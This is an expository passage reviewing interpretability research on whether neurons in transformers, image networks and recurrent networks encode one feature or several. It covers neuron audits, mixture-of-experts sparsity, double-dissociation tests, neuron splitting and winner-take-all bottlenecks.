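Some apparent mixtures disappear when researchers look at a neuron's effect as well as its inputs. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each neuron adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activity, to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that helps answer questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" both times. An automated description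 of when the neuron activates did not mention John. Across the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Tigges and colleagues also define a neuron by its role in the network's computation. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, although some were "genuinely polysemantic".

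To test their understanding, the researchers gave a short description of each neuron to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The alternatives were random text, so describing only the neuron's main mode would often have been enough. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Replacing the missing neuron with this simulation repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair.

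A neuron with a single function can still have nonlinear mixed selectivity, like the cells described earlier that each fire in one condition. Cammarata's percentages therefore suggest that few neurons combine unrelated features, but they do not measure how often neurons compute conjunctions of simpler features.

### How a neuron's responses spread

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's responses spread from one thing to a related one, and then from that to another. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated, but "diy" connects them.

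If features share a neuron by chance or because the network lacks space, there is no reason to expect them to be related. If a neuron's responses instead spread in small steps, copies of the network saved during training should show each step in order. Cammarata followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons in a retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and saw their responses spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

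People are good at finding connections. A determined observer could connect even cat faces and car fronts, because cat eyes and headlights are both round and shiny. A stricter test would have people rate real sequences of responses alongside randomly assembled ones, without knowing which were which.

This kind of sharing could be useful because a neuron that responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself" helps later layers treat them alike. Neuroscientists, by contrast, value nonlinear mixed selectivity because it helps tell inputs apart.

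The polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's last layer look more like a failure of training. Researchers who first studied the network could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in that layer. Cammarata then retrained it with newer architectural improvements that others had designed to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the layer were easily interpretable. A shortage of neurons cannot easily explain the original mixtures if a network of the same size does not have them.

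Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that a small network packs unrelated features together, although under superposition theory a network can also leave out less important distinctions.

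Cammarata now also rejects the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to be spread across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, nothing in the network uses that combination, and nobody seems to have published another circuit like it.

### What an audit can miss

Neurons look most specialised when researchers consider only their strongest responses. Cammarata describes a "Titanic" neuron that responds more weakly to stories about other voyages and to technologies of the era, such as steam engines. In small samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. Cammarata argues that including weaker activations mostly adds related things, but how many functions this gives a neuron depends on what counts as one function.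 Liu and colleagues use a method that breaks a neuron's responses into single conditions and then groups them by meaning. It can split one neuron into separate clusters for causation and preposition use.

Weak responses matter less if the network hardly uses them. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by only 2.9%.

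inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended this test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The figure from Tigges and colleagues also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. By inneratom-ai's calculation, including it raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from about 8% to 18%.

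These results measure how many neurons a model uses at once, not how many things each neuron responds to. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure separately. Even if every neuron responded to only one thing, fully explaining one prediction might require accounting for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The router can also make neurons look more selective. It sends each expert only some of the tokens, so measurements on those tokens cover a narrow range of inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It is unknown whether the same is true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

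Explanations of what a neuron does can also change with the texts researchers use, according to a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that Shone and Dunlap cite. The study also found that random directions in activity space, which do not correspond to any neuron, can seem to have a coherent theme in the inputs that most activate them. Finding such a theme for a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a particular function.

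Shi and colleagues report a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The 90% figure would therefore be more informative if it were compared with the same audit on random directions, a kind of baseline that Tigges and colleagues included in their circuit analysis.

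Ordinary text may also never trigger a neuron's second function. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing neurons on gibberish, malicious prompts and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Auditors looking for dangerous behaviour care most about such unusual inputs.

Monosemantic neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Specialised neurons could then read from and write to a stream that stores its features in superposition.

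### Separate functions in shared neurons

Even when neurons are thoroughly mixed, a network may keep its functions separate. Neuroscientists test for this with a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to recurrent networks that each had 256 units and were trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with choosing the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that have no computation in common.

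The researchers removed one part of the network's activity at every time step, measured accuracy on both tasks, and then did the same with a second part. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative results counted as zero. For example, if removing part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on the first task and 10 on the second, and removing part B lowers it by 50 on the second and 5 on the first, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

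In networks with the softplus activation function, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of units specialised in one of the tasks. Removing the units most associated with each task gave an index of 0.59. In networks with the tanh function, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, only 30% of units specialised and the index was 0.00. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained to save energy separate variables more readily when activity cannot be negative.

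Saha and colleagues then looked for separate functions in combinations of units. They first allowed only rotations of activity space, then general linear transformations, which can also stretch and skew it. In the tanh networks, the index rose to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general transformation. The table compares these results with those for a vision model and a language model, which the researchers scored differently.

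| Allowed transformation | Tanh network, index | Vision, style ratio | Vision, content ratio | Language, syntax score | Language, meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigning whole units | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| General linear | 0.47 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| No separation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the vision model, the researchers used pictures of 100 scenes, each in 100 artistic styles, and looked for one subspace that carried content and another that carried style. The style ratio is the share of a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace that have the same style, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the share of nearest neighbours in the content subspace that have the same content, divided by that share in the style subspace. The language scores similarly compare how well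 two subspaces group sentences with the same grammatical structure or the same meaning. Linear combinations of units separated content from style well, whereas whole units hardly did.

A flexible transformation might create a separation that the network does not use. Saha and colleagues tested this in networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on context. The learned transformation gave an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for transformations fitted to shuffled answers. The method also could not separate two of the 11 tasks when they shared a computation, such as choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay between the stimuli.

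The motion and colour networks also show that a successful probe does not establish that a network relies on the direction the probe finds. The single directions that best predicted motion and colour each explained about 77% of the variance, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. For the vision and language models, Saha and colleagues tested only which pictures or sentences lay close together. Those results show that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the models use them separately.

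The tanh results are evidence against treating mixed neurons as a failure to separate functions, because removing one function can largely spare the other. They do not show that mixing helps, since a network with separate neurons for each task could have the same independence. In the motion and colour networks, rotations failed completely and only general transformations worked. The subspaces were not at right angles, so they did not meet the strictest geometric standard for disentangling.

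### Splitting shared neurons

Reducing sharing is a more direct way to learn whether it helps. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas made of clauses, treating each clause as a feature. A clause is true if four particular inputs are all true, and a formula is true if at least one of its clauses is.

They split each neuron into several and gave each new neuron a different part of the original's inputs. They removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same, then trained both the split network and the original further. One version of the split kept all four inputs of a clause together, and another divided the inputs at random.

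With eight clauses and eight neurons, the original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when clauses stayed together and to 88.7% when the division was random. Random splitting thus produced about half the gain.

A shortage of neurons does not fully explain the original network's errors. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, eight neurons are enough, because each can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) for one clause. The output is 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise, so the readout only needs to detect whether any neuron is active. The network was large enough for this specialised solution, but after training it had clear patterns of weights for only four of the eight clauses.

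The experiment distinguishes combining inputs within a clause, which is needed to detect the clause, from sharing a neuron between clauses, which causes interference. A neuron that detects a clause has to combine four inputs nonlinearly. If those inputs are split evenly between two new neurons that both keep the threshold of 3, neither can fire. A network with one neuron per clause has nonlinear mixed selectivity for the inputs and is monosemantic for the clauses.

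This also helps explain why random splits work less well. Suppose each neuron's inputs are divided at random between two new neurons. The chance that a given new neuron receives all eight inputs of two particular clauses is 1 in 2⁸, and there are twice as many neurons, so the number of these collisions falls by a factor of about 128. But the number of neurons that receive all four inputs of one particular clause also falls, by a factor of about eight. Starting from eight neurons, that leaves one per clause on average, so some clauses will have none. In a larger network, most clauses would still have several.

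In image classification, splitting neurons at random worked about as well as splitting them by estimated features. Kong and colleagues suggest that their estimates did not recover the true features. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, splitting each of 32 neurons into four matched the accuracy of an unsplit network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights generally did worse when the new neurons' inputs overlapped, so extra neurons alone do not explain the gains.

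The benefit shrank as networks became wider, unless the number of classes grew too. This supports the view that sharing neurons is often a compromise forced by having few neurons for many features. If memory for weights is the main limit, a network may do better with more neurons that each have fewer connections. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, so language models might not benefit in the same way.

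*DUNE* (2026) proposes a way to split a polysemantic neuron into one unit per concept without changing the network's behaviour. If an incoming connection clearly matters more to some concepts than to others, only those concepts' units receive it. Otherwise, all the units share its weight equally. For a ReLU neuron, the new units' outputs are guaranteed to add up to the original output only when no unit's weighted sum is positive while another's is negative. The split can therefore change the result for an input that pushes two units in opposite directions. If behaviour stays the same even on such inputs, the network did not need those concepts to share a neuron.

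### Restricting each neuron to one feature

Networks can also learn specialised neurons from the start if their design restricts which codes they can use. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) divided one layer into groups. In each group, the neuron with the largest input outputs 1 and the others output 0. The inputs were scrambled versions of several variables, each with a few categories, and the network had to perform many tasks whose answers depended on weighted sums of those categories.

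Gutheil and colleagues proved that each neuron represents exactly one category if the network perfectly performs enough sufficiently different tasks and the groups match the variables in number and size. For example, suppose the variables a and b are each 0 or 1, and there are two groups of two neurons. One group could represent a and the other the XOR of a and b. All four conditions would then have different patterns, but a linear readout could not recover b, so the tasks rule out this code. The winner-take-all rule also rules out rotating the pure code by 45 degrees, because every output must be 0 or 1.

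In one experiment, each group had ten neurons, more than the number of categories in any variable. Four of five networks still performed every task perfectly, and in all four, each neuron that was ever active signalled only one category. In the fifth, the spare neurons in a group that represented a three-category variable carried information about a second variable. Having spare neurons made this mixing possible, whereas in superposition theory mixing occurs because a network has too few neurons.

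The specialised code also helped with new tasks. A classifier trained on 100 examples of it scored 0.993 on new combinations of categories, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while a classifier trained on 4,400 examples of the scrambled inputs scored 0.973. When the test included a pair of categories that never occurred together in training, the scores were 0.987 with 100 examples of the specialised code and 0.917 with 4,400 examples of the scrambled inputs.

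This comparison does not show that specialised neurons generalise better than mixed ones, because the winner-take-all network had already learned 50 tasks about the same variables, while the other classifier started from the scrambled inputs. Johnston and Fusi found that training on many tasks can produce abstract variables without such a bottleneck, so a fairer comparison would use a network with ordinary neurons trained on the same 50 tasks. The new tasks also used only weighted sums of the categories, so they did not test functions like XOR, for which nonlinear mixing would help. Gutheil and colleagues think that both kinds of code have advantages and that the cortex probably uses a larger family of codes.

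Giving each task its own units does not always help either. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, trained recurrent networks on one task, then a second, then the first again. Some networks had a single group of 50 units, and others had two groups of 25, one for each task. When the initial weights were large, activity was high-dimensional and the two designs performed similarly. When the weights were small, activity was lower-dimensional and the designs diverged, with the divided networks using overlapping subspaces for similar tasks and separate ones for dissimilar tasks. Sharing units may therefore matter little when activity is high-dimensional, but the size of the initial weights also changes how a network learns, so dimensionality may not be the only cause.
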